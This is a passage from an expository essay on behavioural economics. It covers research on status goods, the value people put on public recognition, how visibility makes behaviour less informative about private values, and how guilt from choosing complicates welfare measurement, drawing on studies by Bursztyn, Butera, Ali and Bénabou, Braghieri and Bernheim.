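The bank later lowered the income requirement for its platinum card from about $35,500 to $21,300. Bursztyn and colleagues used the change to test whether a status good loses value when poorer people can get it. In March 2016, callers asked 93 platinum holders who had met the old requirement whether they would switch to a new diamond card. The new card would cost about $3.50 a year more and differ only in colour and design. Of the 51 customers who heard only this, 22 percent said yes, compared with 41 percent of the 42 who also heard about the lower requirement.

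Those percentages represent 11 people in one group and 17 in the other. If the news had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 percent of the time. The customers did have a little money at stake, since everyone who said yes also agreed to pay about $1 for a formal offer once the card was available. Both groups also considered the same two designs, which addresses one weakness of the first experiment.

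Bursztyn and colleagues interpret the result as a positional externality. In their account, customers with lower incomes make the platinum card weaker evidence of wealth, so its existing owners are worse off and look for a more exclusive card. However, the callers said both that banks were giving platinum cards to nearly anyone and that the new lower-income customers could not apply for the diamond card. A customer might have switched because the platinum card now seemed worse, because the diamond card now seemed better, or both. Only the first change would harm people who keep their platinum cards.

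The diamond card may also have appealed to customers who enjoy having what others can't get, even if it impresses nobody. This preference for exclusion is hard to distinguish here from a wish to signal wealth, because keeping poorer customers out also makes the card better evidence of income. An experiment could separate the two motives by using a lottery to decide who may buy a product, since the result of a lottery doesn't depend on income. If people then paid more for the product because others had lost the chance to buy it, they would be valuing exclusion itself. This would create a positional externality even for goods that nobody sees.

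### Avoiding the person at the door

People also make an effort to avoid an audience. It is awkward to refuse to donate to someone on the doorstep, or to tell an interviewer that you didn't vote, and people who know a visitor is coming can avoid the conversation by not answering the door. Stefano DellaVigna and co-authors used this avoidance to estimate the cost of social pressure in charitable giving (2012) and in voting (2017). Butera and colleagues compare both studies with their own.

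Suppose a notice announcing the visit lowers the share of households that open the door from 40 to 35 percent, and a promised payment of $10 brings it back to 40. For the households whose decision changes, the visit is about as unwelcome as losing $10. DellaVigna and co-authors fitted models with explicit utility functions to similar choices. It is a separate question whether the price of avoiding someone also measures a loss of welfare.

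The method requires an assumption about how much people mind avoiding a visitor. Butera and colleagues point out that the voting study assumes people mind only the hassle of ignoring an announced visit. In a signalling model, hiding would also hurt their image, because an observer could work out that the people who hide are mostly those who didn't vote. If people also feel ashamed of hiding, fewer will hide, and the estimate of how much they dislike admitting that they didn't vote will be too low.

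The voting estimates also apply to people who had already voted or stayed at home. If everyone knew before an election that someone would ask whether they had voted, more of them might vote, and admitting to not voting might become more shameful. An estimate made after the election therefore can't show how much worse off a policy of asking everyone would make people.

### Paying to be listed, or to stay off the list

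Butera and colleagues measured image utility more directly, by asking people what they would pay to have a given performance publicized or hidden. They ran their first experiment in 2017 at two North Carolina branches of the YMCA, a non-profit organization that runs gyms and community centres. An anonymous donor gave the YMCA $2 for each day a participant attended during one month. Some participants also joined a recognition programme. At the end of the month, everyone in that programme would receive an email listing each member's name, attendance and donations.

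Before the month began, each participant considered eleven possible levels of attendance, from no visits to 23 or more. For each level, they said whether they would want to be on the list and how much of an $8 reward they would give up to get that outcome. As in the TikTok experiment, the price was drawn at random, so nobody could gain by misstating the amount.

These answers could affect the assignment of only one participant in ten. A computer placed the rest at random, so appearing on the list was not evidence of wanting attention. Random placement also let the researchers measure how publicity changed behaviour. Participants overestimated how often they would come, a problem the researchers avoided by asking about each level separately. Someone who expects 15 visits may pay to join the list and then regret it after making only two.

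Publicity raised attendance by about 1.2 visits, from an average of roughly seven. Ninety-three percent of people would pay to be on or off the list for at least one level of attendance. On average, people would pay to hide a low number of visits and to publicize a high one. For levels close to what each person expected, the amounts ran from about −$4 to $4.

These prices may reflect curiosity as well as image utility, because only people on the list received the email about everyone else. The experiment also can't show whether participants wanted to look healthy or generous, since each visit was evidence of both. Participants stated their prices in advance, so the amounts reflect the pride or shame they expected, not what they felt when the email arrived.

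### How the shape of the curve decides the total

To find out whether recognition makes people better off in total, we have to add up the pride and the shame. Suppose three people are listed with 0, 4 and 8 visits, and each feels proud of having more than 4 and ashamed of having fewer. If each visit above 4 brings pride worth $1 and each visit short of 4 brings shame that costs $1, the payoffs are −$4, $0 and $4, and the total is zero. If each missing visit instead costs $1.50 and each extra one brings $0.75, the payoffs are −$6, $0 and $3, a total loss of $3.

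The second curve is concave, so it flattens as attendance rises. But the total also depends on the standard, the level of attendance at which shame turns into pride. With a standard of 2 visits, the same amounts per visit give −$3, $1.50 and $4.50, for a total gain of $3.

At the YMCA the curve was clearly concave. Even so, total gains and losses among the people on the list were about equal. The quarter who attended least lost the most, and the top half gained. But participants had been attending nearly twice as often as the average member, so most of them looked good by comparison.

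Butera and colleagues therefore used a model to estimate the effect of listing all the YMCA's members publicly. In one version, people care how their attendance compares with a standard based on the average. Listing everyone would then raise attendance by 1.75 visits a month, but the average member's shame would outweigh their pride by the equivalent of $3.41. In principle, the YMCA could raise attendance by the same amount, at no net cost, by charging members who rarely come and paying those who come often. Under the model's assumptions, that would leave every member $3.41 better off than publicity would. Neither dollar figure includes the benefit of the extra exercise.

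The estimated loss depends heavily on the standard of attendance people must meet to feel proud. The estimate of $3.41 is based on a standard of 1.85 times the average attendance, but the data also fit a standard equal to the average. In a replication by Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, the loss shrinks to 4 cents with a standard of 0.87 times the average and becomes a gain of 70 cents with a standard of 0.58 times the average. In a version where people care what their attendance reveals about their motivation, the loss is $1.18 instead of $3.41.

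### Pressing keys for the Red Cross

The standards of 0.87 and 0.58 come from a second set of experiments, which Butera and colleagues ran online in April 2020. Participants raised money for the Red Cross by repeatedly pressing two keys on a computer for up to five minutes. They did this once anonymously, once anonymously while also earning money for themselves, and once knowing that others in the experiment might see their photo, score and rank.

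The participants were in three groups. The largest, with 968 people in the analysis, came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and its members almost certainly didn't know each other. The second group was 384 people, mainly students at the University of California, Berkeley, some of whom may have known each other. The third was 118 classmates in a statistics course at Boston University. The public page also showed the names of people in the two university groups.

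Publicity raised scores by 13 or 14 percent in all three groups, but it affected their well-being very differently. The table shows what the average person in each quarter would pay to have their score made public. It combines each quarter's average score with the fitted curves that Fries reports.

| Quarter of performers | Prolific | Berkeley | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −$0.46 | −$1.63 | −$4.84 |
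| Second | $0.30 | $0.54 | −$2.47 |
| Third | $0.59 | $1.00 | −$0.74 |
| Highest | $0.75 | $1.54 | $0.30 |

Butera and colleagues used people's answers directly and found an overall gain on Prolific, roughly zero effect at Berkeley and a loss at Boston. The dollar amounts are not fully comparable, because Prolific participants could bid up to $10 and the students up to $25. The sign differs mostly because the groups had different standards for feeling proud. Prolific participants began to feel proud at around 540 points, well below their average of 912. The Boston students needed about 1,480 points, though their average was only 924.

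In the abstract of the published version, Butera and colleagues report that high performers gained significantly and low performers lost significantly in every experiment. The evidence is weakest for high performers at Boston. In the 2020 working paper, they write in one place that the top quarter there gained, and in another that no quarter did. The fitted curve puts the high performers' gain at only 30 cents, and that group had fewer than 30 students.

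If the stated prices are accurate, they should predict how people respond to ordinary pay. On Prolific, each additional 10 points made publicity worth 0.93 cents more to people, so publicity should motivate them about as much as a wage of 0.93 cents per 10 points. Publicity raised scores by 105 points, so a wage of 2 cents per 10 points should proportionally raise them by 226. The actual increase was 186 points, which is fairly close for two separate measurements.

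The full model, which also allows for the curve's shape, predicts a somewhat larger increase than occurred. In Fries's corrected version, it predicts 239 points on Prolific, compared with 182 in the data, and the 95 percent interval for the difference just excludes zero. Either people understated what publicity was worth to them, or each additional cent of pay motivated them less than the one before. The predictions for Berkeley and Boston were also too high, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

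### What the replication found

Fries reran the code for the three Red Cross experiments and reproduced all the published results. He found two minor errors. The first assigned the wrong order to some of the rounds. Correcting it raised the estimated effect of publicity at Boston from 104 to 116 points and hardly changed the others. It also revealed that the order of the rounds had affected scores at Berkeley and Boston, which the original analysis had missed. The second error understated how concave the Prolific curve is, giving 0.245 instead of 0.394 on a scale comparable across experiments. Neither correction changed the paper's conclusions.

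Fries also looked at individual curves and found that participants differed in ways the group averages hide. Some gave the same price for every score. Others valued publicity only for very high scores, as if only winning mattered. A third group disliked publicity for very low scores but cared little about the difference between a decent score and an excellent one. Listing only the best performers would appeal most to people who care about winning, while those who fear coming last might be content with a list that left out the lowest scores.

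We don't yet know how common these types are, because each person's curve is based on 18 answers and many were erratic. Fries tried a stricter test for incoherent answers, which allows a person's price to change direction at most once as the score rises. It flagged 164 people on Prolific instead of 42, and 20 at Boston instead of 2. The average effects of publicity on scores held under either rule, but a learner that fitted a separate curve to each person would often fit noise.

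### The audience and the self

Each amount measured in these experiments applies to a particular audience. Butera and colleagues suggest that shame was more common at Boston because classmates know each other, which is consistent with psychological research. The three groups also differed in age, pay and much else, so this is only one possible explanation. The number of onlookers seems to matter less. On Prolific, the researchers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 15, 75 or 300, and neither the participants' scores nor the prices they put on publicity varied with group size. More people could see each score in a large group, but each score probably got less attention.

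The same caution applies to the bank card. Its status was worth $15.50 a year to upper-middle-class customers in Indonesia, where many shoppers recognized the card and many did not. If its owners moved to a city where nobody recognized it, an estimate from Jakarta would be too high.

Self-image is harder to deal with, because people can't hide their choices from themselves. The owner of a platinum card may feel successful when he sees it in his wallet. Telling customers that the bank had picked them at random kept the offer from flattering them, but owning the card still could. In the first experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues had callers tell another 283 customers that they were getting the platinum offer because they were among the bank's top customers. Of these, 23.0 percent accepted, hardly more than the 21.0 percent among customers told the choice was random. The researchers think the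 compliment was probably too weak to change how people saw themselves.

They then tried a stronger method with 405 people on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half wrote about an event that had made them proud, and the others summarized the last film they had seen. Everyone then chose between a $500 voucher for Old Navy, an inexpensive clothing brand, and Armani vouchers worth between $400 and $600, knowing they might win one in a lottery. Among those who wrote about a film, 15 percent preferred $400 at Armani to $500 at Old Navy, compared with 7 percent of those who wrote about a proud moment. The proud group also chose Armani less often at each of the other amounts, though some of these differences could have been due to chance.

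Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that people who feel better about themselves have less need to impress others. But the results also fit a simpler account, in which luxury clothes directly improve their owner's self-image, and someone who already feels proud gains less from them. In that case, some of the demand for a status good would remain even if nobody else saw it. The writing exercise raised measured self-esteem only slightly, and among people who wrote about the film, those with higher self-esteem were no less keen on Armani. Pride may also have affected participants' choices in other ways, such as by improving their self-control.

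In the anonymous round of the Red Cross experiment, participants still knew how hard they had worked, even though the researchers had promised not to match scores to the identities of people whose results they didn't publish. Prolific participants averaged 808 points in that round, and publicity added only about 105. They may have pressed the keys to help the people the Red Cross serves or to feel generous, like the donor in the empty hallway, and we can't tell which from their scores.

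## What does behaviour in front of others reveal about private values?

Publicity raised Red Cross scores on Prolific by an average of 105 points, but Fries found that it affected participants differently, so we can't subtract 105 from each public score to learn what that person would have done unobserved. The same public score could come from someone who cares about the Red Cross and ignores the audience, or from someone who cares little about it and wants to impress.

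### A gift with two causes

Suppose each person's gift to a charity is

a = v + x·m

where v is the amount the person would give if nobody were watching, x is visibility and m is the person's concern for image. Both v and m differ between people, independently of each other, and each has a variance of 1. The variance of gifts is then 1 + x², and the share of it that comes from private value is

1/(1 + x²)

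This share is 1 when visibility is 0, 1/2 when it is 1, and 1/5 when it is 2.

Suppose the private value v averages $10 and the concern for image m averages $3. At visibility 1 the average gift is $13, so a learner that ignored the audience would overestimate the average private value by $3. A learner given the average concern for image could subtract it and get the right answer.

Subtraction doesn't work for individuals, because a woman who gives $15, $2 above the average, may be either more generous than most or more concerned about her image. Half of the variation comes from private value, so if both traits follow bell curves, the best guess is that half of her extra $2 does too, which puts v at $11. At visibility 2 the average gift is $16, and the best guess of v for someone who gives $18 is only $10.40. Watching her give again before the same audience wouldn't help, because her concern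 for image would be just as strong.

With many donors, individual differences in m cancel out, and a learner given the average concern can recover the average private value exactly. But suppose the average concern could be either $2 or $4. Then an average gift of $13 at visibility 1 fits an average private value of either $11 or $9, however many donors the learner observes.

### A government that learns from what people do

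This uncertainty about the average is central to the model in *Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020). A policymaker, such as a government, charity or firm, wants people to contribute to a public good like a park. It also wants to learn how valuable the good is so it can decide how much to contribute itself. It first chooses, at no cost, how visible individual contributions will be. After people contribute, the policymaker observes the average contribution, receives its own imprecise estimate of the good's value and decides how much to contribute.

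Each person knows their own generosity v, has some private evidence about the good's value θ, and knows how much they care about their image, μ. They don't know these things about anyone else. Their image utility is

x·μ·(R − the average generosity)

where R is how generous they expect others to think they are. Someone whom others judge to be average therefore gains and loses nothing. If everyone knows how valuable the good is, each person contributes

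a = v + θ + x·ξ·μ

where ξ is the amount by which observers raise their estimate of a person's generosity for each extra unit contributed.

The formula resembles the one for gifts, but ξ falls as visibility rises, because of the suspicion that Bénabou and Tirole described. With unit variances, ξ equals 1/(1 + x²ξ²), which is also the share of variation due to generosity. This share falls to 1/2 at visibility 2 and to 1/5 at visibility 10. Contributions therefore lose information about generosity more slowly than the simple gift formula implies.

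Visibility also makes contributions more unequal because it affects vain people more than others. In Patel and Cartwright's example, by contrast, people cared equally about esteem, and when they cared enough, most of them worked the same hours.

Individual differences in image concern cancel out in the average contribution, so they don't affect what the policymaker learns. If the policymaker knows the average concern, it can subtract its effect and recover θ. Otherwise it has to subtract its best guess, and any error in the guess is multiplied by x·ξ, which grows with visibility. The policymaker should therefore rely less on contributions the more visible they are, in particular by matching private donations at a lower rate.

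In their earlier working paper, Ali and Bénabou (2016) give the example of a sales team. Salespeople can often tell how well a product suits customers. If the firm publishes each person's sales, the salespeople will try harder, but the firm may then see high sales and not realize that the product needs more work.

People's average concern for their image can change quickly. In an experiment described in Fiorin's dissertation, people could earn a bonus by letting researchers donate to an anti-immigration organization on their behalf. They were less likely to accept if they expected the surveyor to see their decision. This difference disappeared when either the experiment or Donald Trump's election win led them to think he was more popular. Someone who saw only the public decisions might think hostility to immigration had grown, when people had just become less embarrassed to show it.

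### How much privacy is best?

Ali and Bénabou show that even a benevolent policymaker should limit publicity, although it is cheap and makes people contribute more. They quote the judge Richard Posner, who, by contrast, saw little economic reason for the law to protect discreditable personal facts.

If the policymaker knows the average concern for image, it loses no information by making contributions visible. It can then make them just visible enough to offset people's tendency to leave contributing to others. It should not make them more visible than that, because the cost of the extra contributions would exceed their benefit to society.

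Suppose instead that the average concern varies, and the policymaker learns it only after choosing visibility. The policymaker can still work out θ, but contributions now rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the good's value, and greater visibility makes these swings larger. The best visibility is the previous level divided by 1 + (σ/M)², where M is the expected average concern and σ is its standard deviation. If σ is half of M, the best visibility is a fifth lower than before.

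When the policymaker never learns the average concern, publicity also leads it to misjudge how much it should contribute, so the best level of visibility is even lower. That level is still always above zero, because the first small increase in visibility raises contributions and distorts them very little.

To see how large these effects can be, suppose a policymaker gives equal weight to its own costs and the public's. Everyone knows the good's value and cares equally about image, and the expected concern for image is 2, with a standard deviation of 1. In units where the best visibility would be 1 if this concern were known, it falls to 0.8 when the policymaker learns the concern afterwards. If the policymaker never learns it, the best visibility is about 0.74 when its own estimate of θ has a standard error of 1, and about 0.69 when the standard error is 2.

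Finally, a society whose values change fast should keep behaviour more private. When values are stable, the policymaker already knows roughly what people want, but as values change, that knowledge becomes unreliable and current behaviour becomes more valuable as evidence. Ali and Bénabou point out that divorce, homosexuality and unmarried couples living together went from deep stigma to broad acceptance, while overt racism and domestic violence became less acceptable. If people hide such changes because they fear disapproval, the law will be slow to reflect them. For the same reason, the model implies that norms will adapt slowly in small villages, where everyone knows what everyone else does.

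The 2016 paper says only that privacy should "generally" be greater in a fast-changing society. The 2020 version proves this for changes in θ when people know how much they value the behaviour, or when their evidence about a public good is much better than what everyone knew beforehand. Unpredictable changes in the concern for image usually call for more privacy too, but in a middle range they can call for less. Contributions may already be so unreliable that the policymaker hardly uses them, and so loses less from further publicity.

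Paying people is another way to raise contributions. In this model everyone responds equally to a payment, so the policymaker can subtract the payment's effect without losing information. If raising the money had no cost beyond the payments, the policymaker would use payments alone and keep behaviour private. This wouldn't work as well in Bénabou and Tirole's model, where people value money differently and a payment makes their motives harder to infer.

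### Raising the stakes of being judged

People under scrutiny differ in how much they want to look good and in how easily they can do so. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, use "natural action" for what a person would do without scrutiny and "gaming ability" for how easily the person can go beyond it. For example, one borrower may have a high credit score because she is careful with money, and another because he knows which accounts to open and close. As more depends on the score, it reveals less about natural actions and more about gaming ability.

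Public gifts also reveal more than private ones about which donors crave admiration. The share of variation in gifts due to concern for image is 0 at visibility 0, 1/2 at visibility 1 and 4/5 at visibility 2.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the original ones worse informed. If landlords began to check credit scores, borrowers would have more reason to raise their scores, and banks could learn less from the scores about who is careful with money.

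In a follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik study a decision-maker whose own use of the data creates the incentive to manipulate it. Suppose a lender wants to estimate v, the score a borrower would have if no lender looked at it. The lender's estimate rises by b for each extra point of the actual score, and borrowers respond to this, so the actual score becomes

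v + b·m

where m now stands for gaming ability and both traits again have unit variance. Old data from before lenders used the scores would suggest setting b to 1. But once borrowers respond, the mean squared error of the lender's estimates is 1, no better than if it ignored the scores and treated everyone as average.

If the lender keeps updating its rule with new data, b settles at 0.68 and the error falls to 0.32. Committing to a b of about 0.59 works better, because it reduces manipulation and lowers the error to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik prove that, for linear rules in general, the decision-maker should respond less to the data than the latest data seem to justify. Competition makes this hard to sustain, because with b at 0.59 the new data would justify 0.74, and a rival bank could use the scores more fully.

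### What students say in public and in private

In theory, concern for reputation can make what people say completely uninformative. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who has the same goals as the decision-maker but worries about seeming biased. She may recommend a popular policy despite having evidence against it, to protect her reputation. If she worries enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

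In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2021) tested how much information students' statements lose in practice. In an online survey, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10. The topics included removing Confederate statues, reparations for slavery, cultural appropriation and the use of preferred pronouns in class. The researchers promised one group anonymity and hinted to the other that they might share its members' names and answers with other students in the study.

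On average, the public group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. Publicity affected moderates and conservatives more than liberals, so the gap between these groups was one and a half times as large in private as in public. In response to an open-ended question, students in the public group were more likely to defend disrupting the talks of controversial speakers and less likely to mention free speech.

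Listeners could correct for the average shift by subtracting 0.24, and if they knew how much the ideological gap had shrunk, they could scale it back up. Neither change proves that information was lost, so Braghieri tested how well the answers predicted students' demographic characteristics and their behaviour in tasks with real rewards. He used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It was 25 to 50 percent lower for public answers than for private ones.

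Braghieri ran the first version of the experiment in 2019 and another in 2023. In an article about the published study, Orlando reports that public statements were 30 to 50 percent less informative than private ones. Informative here means how well the answers predict other facts about the students, which are only indirect evidence of their values. Private answers are also an imperfect benchmark, because some students may have doubted the promise of anonymity or wanted to think well of themselves.

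Real listeners may lose more information than these figures suggest, because the calculation doesn't account for whether they know how publicity distorts answers. In a separate experiment, Braghieri showed other students the public answers and paid them for accurate guesses about the private ones. They predicted the average shift fairly well, but most didn't recognize that political ideology was the main source of differences in how people responded to publicity, and many thought that white and male students had shifted more than others. They also greatly overestimated how much agreeing with certain statements in public revealed about a student's politics.

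### Tweets and how people behave

Outside surveys, public statements can still predict private behaviour well. For *Virtue Signals*, Angeli and Lowe (2022) emailed 11,450 American academics, pretending to be students who wanted to discuss graduate study and using names randomly varied to be distinctively Black or white. Academics who had tweeted in support of racial justice were 1.9 percentage points more likely to accept a meeting with a Black student than with a white one, while those who never had were 5.3 points less likely.

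An academic might hope that meeting minority students would eventually improve his image too, so Angeli and Lowe also studied a fully private choice. They gave 1,704 Americans a $5 reward and asked how much of it they wanted to donate to the NAACP, a civil rights organization. People who agreed to retweet one of the NAACP's messages donated 53 percent more than those who did not.

The tweets were less informative when more people were watching. Just after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, when academics were under strong pressure to speak out, their tweets about racial justice barely predicted how they treated Black students, but tweets from several months later predicted it well. Similarly, retweets were informative, but original tweets, which draw more attention to their author, added nothing once Angeli and Lowe accounted for retweets.

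Neither comparison isolates the effect of visibility. The murder may have prompted tweets from people who would not normally tweet about racial justice, and people may write original tweets for different reasons than they retweet. The donation study compared retweets with private statements of support by the same people, and the retweets were 23 percent less informative about donations. But if the two were equally informative, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 19 percent of the time.

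Angeli and Lowe asked 1,752 graduate students to predict academics' behaviour, and about half thought the academics' tweets were almost uninformative. Braghieri's students had made the opposite mistake by reading too much into public statements. The graduate students' cynicism may help keep tweets informative, since academics gain less from an insincere tweet if few people believe it.

### When visible acts still inform

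If everyone cares equally about their image, public behaviour can reveal private values completely. Braghieri makes this point with a model in which people weigh the esteem they gain by misstating their views against the drawbacks of doing so. Everyone exaggerates, but listeners who understand this can infer what speakers really think, much as readers of recommendation letters learn to treat mild praise as criticism.

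Even when people care equally about their image, their choices do not always reveal their private values. When most workers in Patel and Cartwright's example chose the same hours, observers could no longer tell them apart. A similar problem can occur on a survey scale if many people exaggerate their answers to 10.

Private behaviour can also be uninformative. Suppose a cause is worth between $2 and $5 to each person, spread evenly over that range, and signing a petition takes $1 worth of effort. In private everyone signs, so the signatures don't show who cares most. Now suppose the list is public and the neighbours dislike the cause. If everyone minds this disapproval as much as losing $3, only people who value the cause at more than $4 will sign, and the signatures identify the third who care most.

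This inference works only because everyone minds the disapproval equally. If half of the people don't mind it at all and the other half mind it as much as losing $6, the first half all sign and the second half all refuse, so the signatures show only who cares what the neighbours think.

Admiration can help in the same way when an act takes too much effort for anyone to do it in private. If signing took $6 worth of effort, nobody would sign without an audience. With admiration worth $2, the third of people who value the cause most would sign. With admiration worth $5, everyone would sign, and the signatures would again not show who cares most. Ali and Bénabou accept that more visibility can make behaviour more informative when many people would otherwise choose the same action. Their main result doesn't cover such cases because it assumes people can contribute any amount and adjust it smoothly.

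## Can choices show who is better off when choosing itself brings pride or guilt?

Someone who chooses in private still knows what she chose, and may feel proud or guilty about it. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) describes Norma, who must divide some money between herself and a friend. She is selfish and would love someone else to give her all of it. But she would feel guilty about taking it all when she could have shared, so she splits the money equally whenever the decision is hers. A learner could predict her choices perfectly and conclude that she likes equal splits. If it then divided money on her behalf, it would give her half when she wanted all of it.

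Bernheim and colleagues call this the non-comparability problem. Norma feels guilty when she takes money for herself but not when someone else gives it to her, so her choices about taking money are a poor guide to how she values being given it.

### A formula for guilt

In the February 2024 draft of the paper, Bernheim and colleagues write the utility of a person like Norma as

U(X, x) = u(x) − [the highest v of any option in X − v(x)]

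where X is the set of available options and x is the one she ends up with. The first term, u(x), is what she would get from x if it simply happened to her. The number v(x) measures how virtuous x is, so the part in brackets is her guilt at falling short of the best she could have done.

Suppose that getting all the money has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while an equal split has a u of 5 and a v of 8. If Norma takes everything, her utility is 10 − 8 = 2. If she splits the money, her utility is 5, so she splits it. But if someone else gives her everything and she has no choice, her utility is 10, because she had no more virtuous option.

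The highest available v is the same whichever option Norma picks, so it doesn't affect her choice. She picks the option with the largest u + v, which is 13 for the split and 10 for taking everything. Nora, who loves sharing and never feels guilty, has a u of 13 for the split and 10 for taking everything, and her v is always 0. She makes the same choices as Norma. Yet if a third party awarded each woman all the money instead of half, Norma would gain 5 and Nora would lose 3. If we observed their choices among more options, we could learn u + v for each new option, but never u or v separately.

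### Why a choice of menus doesn't help

Norma would still feel guilty about taking everything if we first let her choose whether sharing is an option. Suppose she picks a menu that contains only the split, only taking everything, or both, and then picks from that menu. If she picks the menu without the split, she has still turned down a chance to share, so her guilt is still 8 and her utility is still 2. She will pick one of the other menus and split the money, as before. The same thing happens if we let her hand the decision to someone who is certain to give her everything.

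Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove that any pattern of choices is consistent with any situation being the one in which a person is happiest. A choice compares the options within a situation, so we can add the same amount to the utility of every option without changing which is best. In their most extreme example, a person's choices can't rule out that she would be happier with a painful early death as her only option than with a choice between that death and cake, though common sense does. They think economists are usually safe in assuming that people's satisfaction with an outcome doesn't depend on what else they could have had, but they doubt it when people divide money with others.

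Many experimenters assume instead that only the last choice in a sequence brings guilt or pride. If that were true, Norma could choose the menu without the split and feel no guilt, and we would learn what she wants. Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for this assumption. Someone who feels guilty ordering a steak might also feel guilty choosing a steakhouse.

They also prove that we can't test the assumption with choices alone. In a two-stage experiment, participants face the same list of menus whatever they choose, so their choices can't show how they feel about having to choose from that list. An extra stage could let them pick between lists, but picking a list might bring feelings of its own.

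### Envy that people don't act on

Choices can hide a concern for rank in the same way. Kőszegi and Rabin report that in experiments, most people would rather have $11 while an anonymous stranger gets $25 than have $10 each. These people may still be happier when someone else decides that both get $10, but be unwilling to take $15 from a stranger themselves. A learner that sees only their choice might wrongly conclude that they don't mind being behind.

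Surveys give some support to this reading. Kőszegi and Rabin cite one in which people said they would be less satisfied with the settlement of a dispute if the other party got more, even though their own share was the same. They also cite evidence that people are less satisfied with life when their neighbours are better off.

This also weakens the objection that if a chemist cared as much about relative pay as Frank and Sunstein's figures imply, he would spend $6,000 to stop his colleagues from getting a raise. He might suffer from their raises and still think it wrong to block them. Positional externalities could therefore be large even if nobody pays to hold others back.

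### Asking people how they feel

Economists who can't learn enough from choices sometimes use self-reported well-being, people's answers to questions about how happy or satisfied they are. These answers can reflect the guilt or pride of choosing. But if people don't choose what they expect to make them happiest, their answers and their choices will give different measures of what is good for them.

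*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) compared people's choices with their predictions of what would make them happier. Its 2,699 respondents were patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students. In one question, the options were a job paying $80,000 with about seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with about six. Some respondents said which job they would choose, some said which they thought would give them a happier life, and others answered both questions.

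On average, the two answers matched 83 percent of the time. The rate ranged from well below 50 percent to above 95 percent, depending on the scenario, the respondents and the wording. It was lowest for scenarios resembling decisions that students considered important in their lives.

The mismatches also followed a pattern. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but people gave extra weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Someone might therefore take a prestigious job despite expecting to be a little less happy in it.

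One explanation is that people want status for its own sake, so a question about happiness doesn't measure everything they want. Another, which Benjamin and colleagues mention from earlier psychological research, is that people choose mistakenly, giving too much weight to things that look like good reasons and too little to how they will feel. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Its choices were also hypothetical, and people may overstate or understate how much status would sway them.

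In a 2014 study, Benjamin, Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot asked people about many aspects of well-being and used people's choices to weight those aspects. According to Bernheim and colleagues, the study also found that people don't simply choose what they think will make them happiest or most satisfied.

Bernheim and colleagues also object to happiness questions because the wording can change how people weight their feelings. Suppose Norman rates his hunger at 3 and his fatigue at 6, where higher numbers mean he feels better. If he says his overall happiness is 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue. If he says his overall satisfaction is 5, he has given fatigue twice the weight of hunger. The weights come from what he associates with the words "happiness" and "satisfaction", and there is no reason to think either set reflects how much he cares about each feeling.

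### Letting choices set the weights

To solve this, they ask people how each option would make them feel, then use people's choices to estimate how much each feeling matters. Next, they ask how people feel when someone else decides, and apply the same weights. If Norma's choices showed that she strongly dislikes guilt, and she reported guilt only when she decided for herself, we could infer that she would rather be given everything.

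Bernheim and colleagues tried this in 2021 with 2,740 people recruited on MTurk. Each participant was paired with another and made seven choices between a fairer and a less fair division of money. In one, they could keep $2 and give their partner $0.50, or keep $4 and give nothing. In another, they could keep $2 and give $2, or keep $2.50 and give nothing. The share who picked the fairer option ranged from 32 percent in the first of these choices to 83 percent in the second.

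Participants also saw a computer assign them the same divisions. About half could leave some of the games for a payment of $3 to $5. If they left, their partners would get nothing and never learn that there had been a chance to share.

After each decision, participants rated from 1 to 5 how guilty and how proud they felt, how fair and how unfair the division seemed, how satisfied they were with the money, and how happy and how satisfied they were overall. They also rated how they would have felt about the options they had turned down.

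A logit model then related these ratings to what people chose. With the other ratings held fixed, moving guilt from the bottom of the scale to the top made people 13 percentage points less likely to choose an option. The same change in unfairness made them 10 points less likely to choose it, while the effects were +28 points for financial satisfaction, +31 for happiness and +39 for overall satisfaction. Guilt's separate effect suggests that happiness and satisfaction don't capture everything people want. Correcting for noise in the ratings hardly changed these results.

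Bernheim and colleagues converted the weighted ratings into dollars by looking at how the ratings rose when the computer gave the participant more money and the partner nothing. Being given $4 while the partner gets nothing is therefore worth $4 by definition.

Participants were better off when the computer chose for them. When they picked the less fair division, it would have been worth $1.03 more to them if the computer had assigned it. For the fairer division, the difference was $0.37. Across all participants, the fairer division's advantage over the less fair one was $0.80 larger when people chose for themselves. An analyst who relied on choices would therefore overstate how much people benefit from being given the fairer division.

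Unlike Norma, the average participant preferred $2 each to $4 for themselves alone even when the computer decided, though by a smaller margin than when they chose. Choosing the equal split was worth $4.34 on average, and choosing to keep everything was worth $2.31. When the computer decided, the equal split was worth more than $4.34, and getting everything was worth $4. Across the seven games, relying on choices would exaggerate the share of people who are better off with the fairer division by 7 to a little over 15 percent. If the true share were 60 percent, the estimate would be between 64 and about 69 percent.

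It is surprising that people were also worse off when they chose the fairer division themselves, since they reported much more pride than when the computer assigned it. One reason may be that choosers can see the money they are giving up. For some participants, the computer displayed the option it had rejected. The fairer division was then worth $0.38 less, and choosing it oneself was no longer clearly worse than being assigned it. For the less fair division, choosing it oneself was still worse by $0.76. (The introduction to the 2024 draft said that this difference had disappeared, but the 2025 revision reports that it remained.)

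The experiment also gives some evidence about whether people care what their partner thinks. People who kept everything in a game knew that their partner would find out. People valued leaving the game with the same amount of money, without their partner ever knowing, at $1.15 more than keeping everything in the game. Some of this gap may reflect concern about the partner's opinion, but leaving quietly may also feel less selfish than refusing to share. People still valued leaving less than getting the same money from the computer, so they seem to feel some guilt even when nobody finds out.

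### What people pay to avoid being asked

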